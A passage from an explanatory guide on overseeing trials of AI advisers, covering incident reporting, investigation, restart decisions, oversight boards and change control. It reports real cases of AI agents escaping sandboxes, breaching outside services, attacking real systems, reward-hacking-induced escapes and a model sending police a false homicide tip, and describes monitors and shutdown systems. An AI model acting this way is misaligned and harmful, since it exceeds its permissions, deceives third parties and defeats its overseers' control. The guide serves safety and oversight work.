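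The CAA receives tens of thousands of mandatory safety reports a month, which staff sort and label so that experts can look for patterns. A vague report about an AI adviser's turns could easily be overlooked. The trial team therefore needs its own short reporting form, in addition to the mandatory reports, with a label for advice that seemed wrong even if nothing happened. The team should also tell each person what it did about their report.

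Confidentiality is harder to guarantee in a small trial. If six controllers take turns working one sector, and the log shows who was on duty for every recommendation, removing a name from a report won't hide who wrote it. The trial's rules should bar managers from using the logs to discipline or rank controllers, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate violation, as in just culture. Controllers should have that promise in writing before the first session.

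## What happens after something goes wrong

When a report of a problem arrives, the trial team first has to decide what kind of event it describes. An incident is an event that caused harm or broke a safety limit. A near miss could have done so but did not. A serious incident is one grave enough for the law to treat separately. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses the term when an AI system's malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

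- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

Many events in a trial are harder to place.

| Event | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controller accepts a turn, and two aircraft pass 4 miles apart | Incident | It broke the 5-mile limit, although nobody came to harm |
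| Controller catches advice that would have left 4 miles | Near miss | Only the controller prevented an incident |
| Controller rejects good advice, and the aircraft pass 4 miles apart | Incident | The limit applies whoever made the mistake |
| Agent recommends a needlessly long route | Neither | Following it would have wasted fuel but broken no limit |
| Agent in a shadow trial recommends a dangerous turn | Neither, strictly | Nobody could have acted on it, but engineers should investigate it like a near miss |
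| Prescription chatbot escalates a simple request, and the patient runs out of medicine and falls ill | Incident | Too much caution can also cause harm |

Bad advice that a supervisor caught is probably the most common of these. It is some of the best evidence about the bad advice nobody noticed, which is a reason to count it even if catching it was the supervisor's job and the trial worked as intended. If supervisors catch two thirds of the agent's unsafe advice, for example, one piece gets through for every two they catch.

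Counting every near miss creates work. If the agent makes 200 recommendations a day, 1% are unsafe, and controllers catch two thirds of those, there will be about 75 near misses in eight weeks. The team can log every one, fully investigate the first of each kind, and reopen an investigation if near misses of that kind accumulate faster than expected.

### The first hours

The response to an incident has seven steps: contain the problem, preserve the evidence, classify the event, notify people, investigate, correct the fault and decide whether to restart. The steps overlap, since the team usually has to notify people before it knows the cause. But the team has to preserve the evidence before repairing anything, because an engineer who reinstalls the software may erase the only record of what went wrong.

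Containment starts with switching the system off, which the controller or safety officer can do under the escalation rules. The team must then deal with advice that people have already followed. In air traffic control, old advice stops mattering within minutes. But if Utah's chatbot wrongly renewed prescriptions for a blood thinner, the patients would still have the pills after the state suspended the chatbot, so someone would have to identify and phone them.

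Some effects of an incident can't be reversed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and submitted the work to a public contest on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

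The team preserves the evidence by copying the logs and keeping the exact version of the system that was running. The controllers involved should write separate accounts the same day, before they discuss the event. Under the AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Someone outside the engineering team should make the first classification, which is provisional. The classification matters because it may determine which procedure applies. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI put its models' July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, through its ordinary security process and disclosed it the next day. OpenAI regarded its agents' activity on a wiki as misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), which neither it nor the wider industry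 had a standard for reporting. In the air traffic trial, bad advice could look like a software bug to the safety department and a control-room matter to the engineers, so the rules should require that it be reported to both.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a procedure for disclosing misalignment that OpenAI announced in September. The company promised to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. The extra time makes sense for a full report, but it delays many of the cases that outsiders most need to hear about. OpenAI can issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, and a trial team should always send one privately, at that stage, to anyone its system may have affected. In that first notice,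 the team need only say what happened, what it has switched off and when it will write again.

### Reporting deadlines

The law limits how long an organisation can wait before it tells the authorities. The table gives these limits as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | What an organisation must report | Deadline | Would it cover a trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Serious incidents, as defined above | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Mainly covers high-risk systems already on the EU market |
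| EU AI Act, real-world testing | Serious incidents during a test | The same, but the tester must also reduce the risk immediately or suspend the test | Yes, if the system is high-risk and the test is in the EU |
| UK aviation occurrence reporting | Events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety | 72 hours | Yes, including the air traffic trial |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the largest AI models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Rarely |
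| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | Rarely |

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems. They now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, the two EU rules in the table probably apply to few trials, if any. For medical devices, the Act leaves most incident reporting to the existing device laws.

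The aviation rule is the only one in the table that would cover the Turing Institute's scenario. UK law defines an occurrence broadly enough to include an event that would have endangered an aircraft if nobody had corrected it, so bad advice that a controller caught can qualify. Staff must report only listed types of event that may pose a significant risk, such as a loss of separation, but they can report others voluntarily. An individual has 72 hours to report to the organisation, which has another 72 to tell the CAA, so the regulator could lawfully hear about a near miss as late as six days afterwards. That is too slow for a trial of a new kind of system, so the trial's own rules should require a report the same day.

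The two American laws put duties on the developers of very large models, not on the hospitals or control rooms that use them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under the California and EU laws, applies to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it mainly covers events involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk. A single wrongly renewed prescription in Utah would be very unlikely to meet California's definition. Doctronic's duty to report harm comes from its agreement with Utah.

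These deadlines start when somebody learns of the event or, in some cases, establishes that the AI probably caused it, so an organisation that takes months to notice an event can still meet them.

### Finding a cause without an explanation

Suppose two aircraft are flying at 480 knots on paths that cross at right angles. When each is 42 miles from the crossing point, the agent recommends that one turn 10 degrees, which would leave 5.2 miles between them. The controller accepts, but the pilot misses the first call and starts the turn a minute late, so the aircraft pass 4.2 miles apart.

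The investigators replay the logged inputs through the same version of the agent, then change one thing at a time. The invented results below illustrate the reasoning.

| What the investigators change | Agent's advice | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Turn 10 degrees | The log and the version are right |
| Replace the radar positions it received with corrected ones | Turn 10 degrees | Late or faulty radar data did not cause the advice |
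| Start both aircraft 8 miles closer | Turn 20 degrees | The agent allows for distance |
| Make the simulated pilot respond a minute late | Turn 10 degrees | The agent makes no allowance for a slow response |

The unchanged replay is essential because if it produces different advice from the original, the log is incomplete or the team has the wrong version of the system, and the other results are meaningless.

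The investigators found this fault only by changing the simulated world. Changing the agent's inputs could not have exposed it, because the agent's state consists of ten numbers about the two aircraft, and none describes how quickly a pilot will respond. Investigators would change the simulated world in this way only if someone suspected that the pilot's delay mattered, so people still have to think of a possible cause before a replay can test it.

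Two inputs can also cause a fault together when neither would alone. Ten inputs form only 45 pairs, so a computer can test many combinations of values for each pair. A system that reads pages of medical notes has far too many combinations to test this way.

Replays are also less conclusive with large language models, because the same input can produce different outputs. When OpenAI replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, it warned that the model might not repeat the behaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. If a model gives a particular piece of bad advice 5% of the time, 20 replays have a 36% chance of missing it. One clean replay is therefore weak evidence that a change has worked, and investigators have to compare how often the bad advice appears before and after the change.

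Some of Anthropic's Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests in which they had been told that everything was simulated. To test whether the models attacked because they believed this, investigators edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then let it continue. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. The false belief therefore can't fully explain the attacks.

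Anthropic also suspected that flawed training exercises, in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, had contributed to the behaviour. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 such exercises. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed exercises can produce this kind of behaviour, but not how much they contributed to the real incidents. Anthropic doesn't consider them the only cause.

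Once the investigators have a suspected cause, they can search past records for the same pattern. In the air traffic example, each minute's delay before a 10-degree turn reduces separation by about one mile. A one-minute delay would therefore have brought nearly all aircraft with less than 6 miles of planned separation too close, so the investigators can look for every 10-degree turn at a similar crossing that would have left less than that distance. If they find 300, the incident wasn't a freak event, even though the other 299 ended safely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a much larger search of this kind. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, which pointed the investigators to a shared cause outside the models.

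The investigation also has to cover the people and the organisation. Investigators need to find out why the controller accepted a turn that left only 0.2 miles to spare, whether the sector was too busy to check it, whether other controllers had widened similar turns, and whether anybody told the board. A finding that the controller should have noticed is rarely useful, because the next controller will face the same screen and traffic.

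Anthropic's account describes several problems that engineers can fix without knowing why the model behaved as it did. The company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the set-up of the test environment, and nobody had noticed that the environment was connected to the internet. The prompt told the models they had no internet access when it should have told them not to use it. In a separate review of its training exercises, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automatic warnings as false alarms.

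An investigation like this needs records of:

- every input the system received, with the time of each measurement and the time it arrived
- the exact version of the model and surrounding software, including any random settings
- what the screen showed, and for how long
- what the person did, with recordings of any instructions they gave
- who was on duty, and how much traffic or how many patients they were handling
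- every alert, who acknowledged it and when
- earlier reports, overrides and design decisions that might be relevant

The system's inputs often take the least storage. Ten numbers recorded every six seconds for a pair of aircraft come to about one megabyte a day. The team is more likely to lack a record of what the screen showed, and without one it can't tell whether a controller ignored a warning or never saw it.

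### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Two AI companies' responses to incidents in 2026 show how these steps can go in practice. The systems were agents under test rather than advisers to a human decision-maker, so nobody had to approve each action before it took effect. The cases are evidence of how quickly an organisation can detect a problem, stop it and decide whether to restart, but not of whether supervisors catch bad advice.

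*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October, disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages during a test. One page had a tip form, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

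The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Detection took 72 days, and public disclosure another 11. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They had also missed the tip, because the email notifying them of it went to spam.

A stricter reporting deadline would have made little difference, because even if Anthropic had told the police within an hour of finding the tip, they would have heard about it more than two months late. The delay came mostly from how the company checked its tests. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally used software to review only a sample of records afterwards, and a sample will usually miss something that happens only once.

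A search based on past incidents can easily miss different kinds of incident. After its July incidents, Anthropic had also searched the records of recent internal tests, but only those of unreleased models, and only for sandbox faults. The search did not cover the Haiku 4.5 test, because the model was already on sale and the test was supposed to use the internet.

The case also shows why the definition of "incident" can't depend on whether the system broke a rule. The instructions ruled out logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but they didn't forbid the model from submitting other forms. A list of forbidden actions will nearly always leave something out. For a test on strangers' websites, a safer rule would have let the model read pages and draft answers but required permission before it sent anything.

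Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, not just the test that had produced the tip. This was proportionate because the same review had found Claude models exploiting flaws in outside servers and getting around restrictions on paid data, and the company couldn't yet know how far the problem extended. It said it would restore access once it confirmed that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

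"Reliably" needs a numerical definition. By the 3/n rule, a monitor that catches all of 60 planted examples may still miss up to 5% of similar cases. The monitor must also intervene before the model acts, since an alert after the model submits a form is too late. Anthropic had already built a monitor that blocks attempted sandbox escapes, and would need a similar one for ordinary-looking actions on ordinary websites.

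### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI detected its September incident much faster. On 20 September, an agent in training was working on a search task without internet access. It found it could reach the system that looks up website addresses, and used that system to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent kept running for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

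OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already said in August that staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule applied here, the agent ran for about two hours longer than it should have. The rule rightly lets staff stop an activity without first showing that something is wrong, but someone still has to keep track of the 30 minutes.

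After an incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It published a report on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's two conditions for restarting, which were to confirm that the gap was closed and to carry out more "red-teaming", in which testers try to break the system's defences. OpenAI also abandoned the training run that had produced the incident and planned a new one.

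This was the company's second pause in three months, and Kahn concluded that the security improvements after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient. They had failed to prevent another escape, but detection had improved since July. An internal service that the agents had misused broke down on July 4, but OpenAI did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until July 20.

In November, OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI will investigate any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and an internal safety group makes the decision when people disagree.

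OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. The system works even if the researcher who wrote the program forgot to include a stop function, and it also stops the models if it fails. In September, however, most of the delay came between the alert and the decision to stop, and the system can't shorten that delay unless the alert triggers the halt automatically. The acceptable delay also depends on the job. An aircraft at 480 knots flies 4.7 nautical miles in 35 seconds, almost the whole minimum separation, so a controller needs to be able to remove the agent's advice at once.

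A trial team should regularly test its automatic stop by triggering it. OpenAI's monitor worked and a person responded within minutes, but neither could make up for the failed shutdown.

### Restarting when the cause is only partly known

When OpenAI restarted, it knew how the agent had got out but did not fully understand why a model looks for a way out. The company closed the gap with two independent barriers and said that research could not yet rely on a model's good behaviour to prevent harm. Anthropic also relied on containment when it resumed its cybersecurity tests in August, while it was still studying why its models had attacked real systems.

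Investigators may never be able to fully explain why a neural network failed, but some people would object to returning it to use without that explanation. They are right if the next failure could kill people and nothing else would prevent it. Their requirement is too strict if an independent safeguard would stop the failure whatever its cause.

An adviser is harder to contain than an agent in a sandbox, because its output has to reach a person to be useful. But software can check the advice before the person sees it. In the air traffic example, a separate program with its own radar link could calculate how far apart the aircraft would pass if the pilot responded a minute late, and withhold any turn that left less than 5 miles between them. It would have withheld the 10-degree turn whether the cause was bad radar data or the agent's priorities. It would not catch a different fault, such as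 a turn towards a third aircraft that it didn't check.

If investigators know what triggers a fault, they can test the repair directly. When the trigger is a late pilot response, which happens in only about one of every 1,000 encounters between aircraft, a good record after the restart is weak evidence that the repair worked. In a simulator, investigators can make the pilot respond late in every run. If aircraft lose separation in 60 of 100 such runs with the old version and in none of 300 with the retrained one, the retrained version's failure rate when a pilot responds late is probably below 1%. If the simulated delays resemble real ones, its rate of this failure across all encounters would then be below one in 100,000.

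The team can't run that test without a known trigger. Suppose the investigators have narrowed the cause to either a brief data fault, which they consider 70% likely, or a misweighted reward, which they consider 30% likely. If the engineers repair only the data link, there is a 30% chance that the problem remains. They should repair both, even though one of the repairs will be unnecessary.

OpenAI used a more practical test earlier in the year. After its long-running model got around several restrictions, the company paused access, added safeguards and replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught many more of the bad actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks without a serious problem. This is reasonable evidence for a limited restart, but the replays covered only a small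 set of known failures, and OpenAI had used such failures to design the safeguards. The test would have been stronger if OpenAI had withheld some of the failures from the people who built the safeguards.

A trial can usually restart in stages. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI checked each job separately before letting it resume. In August, Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning but was keeping some high-risk exercises paused until someone reviewed them by hand. An air traffic team could start with a few days in shadow mode, then allow advice only in quiet traffic and only for wide turns. Before the restart, the board should decide what would halt the trial again. If a second event resembles the first, the explanation for the first was probably wrong, and the team should reopen the investigation instead of repeating the repair.

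The restart decision needs a written argument that someone outside the team can challenge. Eight days into its September pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier training run. For a trial, the document should state what failed, the causes that the evidence has ruled out, the causes that remain possible, and what protects people from each remaining cause.

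Controllers should get a short version of the investigation's findings before their first session with the restarted agent. If the investigators still don't know why it recommended one unsafe turn, controllers need to know that when they check the next turns it recommends.

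## Oversight boards and periodic review

Before a paused trial restarts, a trial oversight board from outside the engineering team has to judge whether the argument for restarting is good enough. The board also reviews evidence as it accumulates and decides or advises whether the trial should continue. An organisation may think it already has such a board because several other committees look similar.

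| Body | What it considers | When it acts | Does it see results during the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial oversight board | Whether this trial should continue, change or stop | Throughout the trial | Yes, in full |
| Research ethics committee | Whether it is acceptable to expose people to the trial | Mainly before the start | Usually only summaries |
| Project steering group | Staff, money and timetable | Throughout the project | Progress, but ideally not how the system compares with normal practice |
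| Company AI ethics board | Which uses of AI fit the company's principles | Across many products | Seldom |

An ethics committee that approves a trial won't know what the system does afterwards unless somebody reports it. A steering group follows the trial closely, but its members have a budget and a deadline, and some of them may have designed the system. A company's ethics board depends heavily on the company's goodwill. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted 8–4 against a limited pilot of drones carrying Tasers. Within weeks the company announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and Axon then paused the project.

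### The model from clinical trials

The most developed form of oversight board is medicine's data monitoring committee. CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees* (2025), recommendations from a US partnership that works to improve clinical trials, advises using one when somebody needs to review results for each treatment group before the trial ends. The decision depends more on the risk to participants than on the size of the trial.

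In a masked (or blinded) trial, patients and their doctors don't know who is getting which treatment. The committee sees the unmasked results, but the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, does not. Many of the committee's rules are meant to keep these results confidential, because people who know that one group is doing better may enrol different patients, treat patients differently or lose interest in finishing the trial.

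The committee and the sponsor agree on a charter before the first patient enrols. It covers the committee's role, membership and quorum, and what happens if the sponsor disagrees with its advice. The committee needs clinicians who know the disease and statisticians who know how to monitor a trial, and CTTI suggests that an ethicist or patient advocate may also help. Members should be independent of the sponsor, which is difficult in a small field where most senior researchers have worked with it. CTTI accepts minor links, such as having served on a committee for one of the sponsor's other products years earlier, if the member discloses them. Members declare any new connections at every meeting and may have to resign over them.

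The sponsor's trial leaders can attend each meeting's open session, which covers matters such as enrolment and data quality. In the closed session, the committee and its statisticians compare the treatment groups. The committee can call an extra meeting or request a new analysis without telling the sponsor, since the request alone might suggest that something was wrong. It also words its recommendations as briefly as possible. CTTI advises against giving the committee any part in redesigning the trial once members have seen unmasked results, because they could pick a target they already knew the treatment would meet.

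The committee only advises. It sends its recommendation to a leadership group that can act on it, not to the people who carry out the trial. If the two groups can't agree, the sponsor decides, but CTTI expects the sponsor to send its decision, its reasons and the committee's written recommendation to the regulator and the ethics committee. Either of these can then act independently.

### What has to change for an AI adviser

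A board for the air traffic trial would need controllers, a statistician, a specialist in how people work with automation, and someone who can question the engineers about the reward and the training data. Independent controllers would be hard to find, because NATS controls most UK airspace and so has probably employed most of the UK controllers with the right experience. The board could look for retired controllers and controllers from other countries.

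Data monitoring committees have little contact with the people running a trial. An AI oversight board with as little contact would lose its best source of information about small oddities, because working controllers are the ones who notice that a turn felt tight. The board should read the controllers' reports in the original wording and hear from some controllers at each meeting, without their managers in the room.

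CTTI advises committees against routinely reviewing every adverse event individually. A board overseeing an AI trial should still look closely at the first event of each kind, because an AI system's faults, unlike most drug reactions, tend to recur in every similar case.

Masking also works differently, because controllers will always know whether the agent is on. The engineers and NATS managers need to hear about individual faults quickly, but they don't need a running comparison of sessions with and without the agent. The board can report each fault to them immediately and keep the overall comparison for its closed sessions.

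An AI adviser, unlike a drug, may change during the trial. The board's reports should therefore give results for each version separately, and the board should decide whether to combine them.

### The dispute over Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's Medical Licensing Board was never the oversight board for Doctronic's prescription pilot, and its dispute with the state was partly about whether it should have had a say. Its 14 members are nine doctors, three physician assistants and two members of the public. The board advises the state's licensing division and spends much of its time on individual practitioners' cases.

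On 20 April 2026, eight of the doctors and all three physician assistants on the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter to the state. They asked it to suspend the pilot immediately, "pending further discussion", and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and interactions, adjust the dose and make sure the drug still works. Patients who renew without these checks might stay on an outdated treatment for years. The signatories also alleged that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden patient safety, but offered no evidence.

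The state refused the next day, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce added that several medical professionals, whom it did not name, had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had adopted many of their suggestions. It argued that the chatbot makes the kind of checks the board had described and that the legislature had created the Office to run such tests. It denied having any financial interest in the outcome and pointed out that the board's role was advisory. In a footnote, it objected that the board should have produced the letter in a public meeting, as state law requires.

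Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the board's call for suspension, and the American College of Physicians urged the board to press for strong safeguards. Doctronic's founders replied that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. They attributed 125,000 deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed.

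The state had the better argument on immediate safety, because suspending the trial would have removed little risk while doctors approved every renewal. The board's medical argument applied much more strongly to phase two, in which reviews would happen after the fact. If the board had asked the state to stay in phase one until the board had examined the results, the state could not have used its main reason for refusing.

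The board's mandate was unclear from the start. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that it unanimously ratified the letter at a public meeting on 21 May, with both public members, who had not signed the letter, present. It also voted to hold a joint meeting with the Office. At that meeting, on 18 June, the chair still had to ask whether the board had the authority to propose a working group. The Utah Medical Board recorded that James Sutton, one of the physician assistants, said the project had begun with "how do we do this" and not "should we do this". The board had little precedent to draw on, as representatives of the national federation of medical boards explained that its guidance covered AI as a tool to assist clinicians, not AI that acts autonomously.

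Timing made the dispute worse. The board normally meets every two months, and if it kept to that schedule in 2025, it met in November, between the signing in October and the launch in December. Putting the pilot on that agenda might have prevented much of the argument. The schedule also hampered the board later, since 31 days passed between its letter and the vote that ratified it. An oversight board's charter needs to include a lawful way to meet at short notice.

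The board also asked for suspension without citing any results from the pilot. The state then offered to share the agreement rates and escalation figures as they became available. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the board, the Office reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The slides give no figures for this, and the published five-month results can't confirm it, because second doctors reviewed only disputed renewals. To evaluate such a claim, a board needs to know the number of cases and how the reviewers chose them.

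Nobody independent of the agreement handled the complaint. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the licensing division had both signed the agreement with Doctronic, and their directors also signed the refusal. In CTTI's model, the board's advice would have gone to people not carrying out the trial, and an outside regulator would have received both sides' reasons.

The board has since gained some influence. It has set up an AI working group that meets regularly with the Office to discuss proposals and safeguards, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Office has also tightened Doctronic's terms. Each group of drugs now moves to phase two only after 250 renewals within that group, instead of 250 overall, and only with the Office's approval. Nolla Health worked with the board before launching an AI that issues first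 prescriptions for acne in September 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The working group's published role is mostly to review proposals before launch, so it is less clear how much the board sees of a pilot's results afterwards.

### Advice or command

There are good reasons to give an oversight board only an advisory role. The organisation running the service has the legal duty to keep it safe, employs the staff and knows what else a halt would disrupt, while a part-time board sees the operation only occasionally. If the board could end a trial on its own authority, its members might hesitate longer before calling for a halt. A sponsor that had to obey the board would also have more reason to appoint friendly members.

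The case for binding powers depends on who bears the harm. With the 99-to-1 ratio of harms used earlier, pausing is better whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1%. But passengers or patients suffer most of the harm from continuing, while the sponsor bears most of the harm from pausing. A sponsor that gave the harm from continuing only a tenth of its true weight would continue until the chance of a fault was above about 9%. It might do this without being dishonest, because it feels the effects of a pause more directly.

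The best arrangement is probably to give the board binding power over pauses and leave most other decisions to the sponsor. Either could stop the trial, but both would have to agree to restart it. A sponsor that thought a pause was mistaken could ask the regulator to lift it, giving reasons in writing. The sponsor would decide on budgets and redesigns after hearing the board's advice.

An oversight board needs good information even if its decisions are binding. If Utah's board had been able to pause the pilot in April, it would apparently have done so before examining any results. The board should therefore have a right to the data from the first day, whatever its other powers.

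### Fixed dates, triggers and written decisions

Periodic review means the board examines the trial on dates set in advance, even if nothing seems wrong. Some faults never trigger an alarm, and people who see a system every day can get used to its oddities.

If a fault causes one faulty clearance every ten days, as in the earlier example, and begins at a random time between two quarterly meetings, it will cause an average of four or five faulty clearances before the board next meets. With fortnightly meetings, the average would be 0.7. CTTI recommends that a data monitoring committee meet in person once a year and hold its other meetings remotely. The board of an eight-week air traffic trial needs to meet roughly every fortnight.

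Some events should trigger a review before the next scheduled one. These include an incident, a statistical alarm, a new version of the system, a cluster of similar overrides and the resignation of a key member of staff. In the Utah pilots where AI can begin a treatment, the company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The AI then loses its autonomy immediately, and doctors go back to reviewing everything. It is right to remove autonomy before the review because this protects patients while the review takes place.

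The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* also sets a regular schedule. Companies send data every month and meet the Office to discuss it. Every quarter they also publish a report that should give the pilot's current phase, the results that justified each move to a new phase, and how often doctors disagreed with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with each other. By the end of the 11th month, the company reports on safety and benefits and can ask for an extension. This is a good schedule, and the comparison with doctors' own disagreements would fill an important gap in Doctronic's published results. However, the company takes part in the monthly review, so the Office also needs time to discuss the evidence without the company, as a data monitoring committee does in its closed session.

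A standing agenda makes it harder for anyone to leave out an awkward subject. For the air traffic trial it might be:

1. Did everyone do what the last decision required?
2. Which versions ran, and what changed?
3. How do the results compare with the original limits?
4. Which incidents, near misses and staff reports remain unexplained?
5. Which measurements are late or missing?
6. Is there any evidence of benefit yet?
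7. Should the trial continue, change or stop?

The last item should always produce a written decision. For example, the board might write: "Continue until 14 June with version 3, in daytime traffic only. Separation results are within the limit. Two members wanted to exclude thunderstorms, because only nine of the cases so far involved them." This records what the board allowed, which evidence it relied on and where its members disagreed. Because the permission has an end date, the trial pauses if the board fails to meet by then.

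Doctronic's first term worked in much the same way. It ended in October 2026, and the Office describes any continuation as "a decision this office has to make rather than an automatic renewal". Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (1 December 2026) still refers to the pilot as running, so the Office has presumably extended it, though it does not appear to have published its reasons.

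### When an updated system needs new evidence

Change control is the procedure for deciding what evidence an updated system needs before people use it. If every update requires a full set of new entry evidence, the team will put off useful repairs, but if no update requires it, the system may gradually turn into one that nobody has tested.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a manufacturer to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes in advance, along with the method for testing them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in 2022, and the agency issued guidance on plans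 for AI devices in December 2024.

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the system, test the result and release the update, and includes the standard each new version must meet. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan can't cover turning a tool for reading chest X-rays into one that diagnoses skin cancer.

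A plan for the air traffic agent might let engineers retrain it on more recent traffic if the reward, inputs and sector stay the same. Other changes would need different evidence.

| Change | What it could affect | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster computer, same network | When the advice appears | Replay old traffic and confirm that the advice is identical and on time |
| New screen layout | How controllers respond | Simulator sessions with planted errors |
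| Retraining on recent traffic | Some of the advice | Hidden exam exercises, a replay and two weeks in shadow mode |
| New weights in the reward | Potentially all of the advice | All the entry criteria again |
| Night shifts or a second sector | How well the old advice fits | Entry criteria for the new conditions, and a new count of cases |

Replaying recorded traffic can save assessors a lot of work. Suppose engineers run the retrained agent on the 11,200 situations recorded during an eight-week trial, and its advice differs from the old version's in 3% of them. Assessors can then concentrate on those 336 cases, ideally without knowing which version gave which advice. If they find nothing unsafe in the new advice, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.9% on the rate of unsafe advice in such cases. But the old agent and its controllers had already influenced the recorded traffic. A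 series of different instructions could lead to situations that the recordings don't contain, so the new version also needs simulator runs in which its instructions take effect.

Small updates can add up to a large loss of quality. Suppose the agent meets 98% of its exit agreements, and the plan allows each version to be up to half a percentage point worse than the one before. After six updates the figure could be 95%, even though every update passed. In drug trials, statisticians call this problem "biocreep". The solution is to compare each new version with the one that entered the trial as well as with its predecessor.

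Repeated attempts can also let a bad version through. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the engineers submit ten, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, and the record should include the failures. Each attempt also needs new test cases.

A supplier may update or withdraw a language model during a trial that depends on it. Penda Health's AI Consult, for example, relies on a model from OpenAI. The trial team's contract should allow the team to keep one version and require the supplier to give notice of any change. The team can also run the same few hundred test cases every week to check for changes the supplier didn't mention.

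The FDA's model suits a finished product better than a trial. Manufacturers use these plans for changes they can foresee, but a trial often exposes unexpected faults. Each new version also divides the evidence between versions, so a trial that lasts only eight weeks should probably allow no planned changes within a stage. If the system needs an urgent repair, the team can switch it to shadow mode until the board has reviewed the repaired version.

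### The trial's living record

Board members, engineers and regulators may join a trial after it has started, or have to investigate it years later. They need a record that the team updates throughout the trial without deleting earlier entries.

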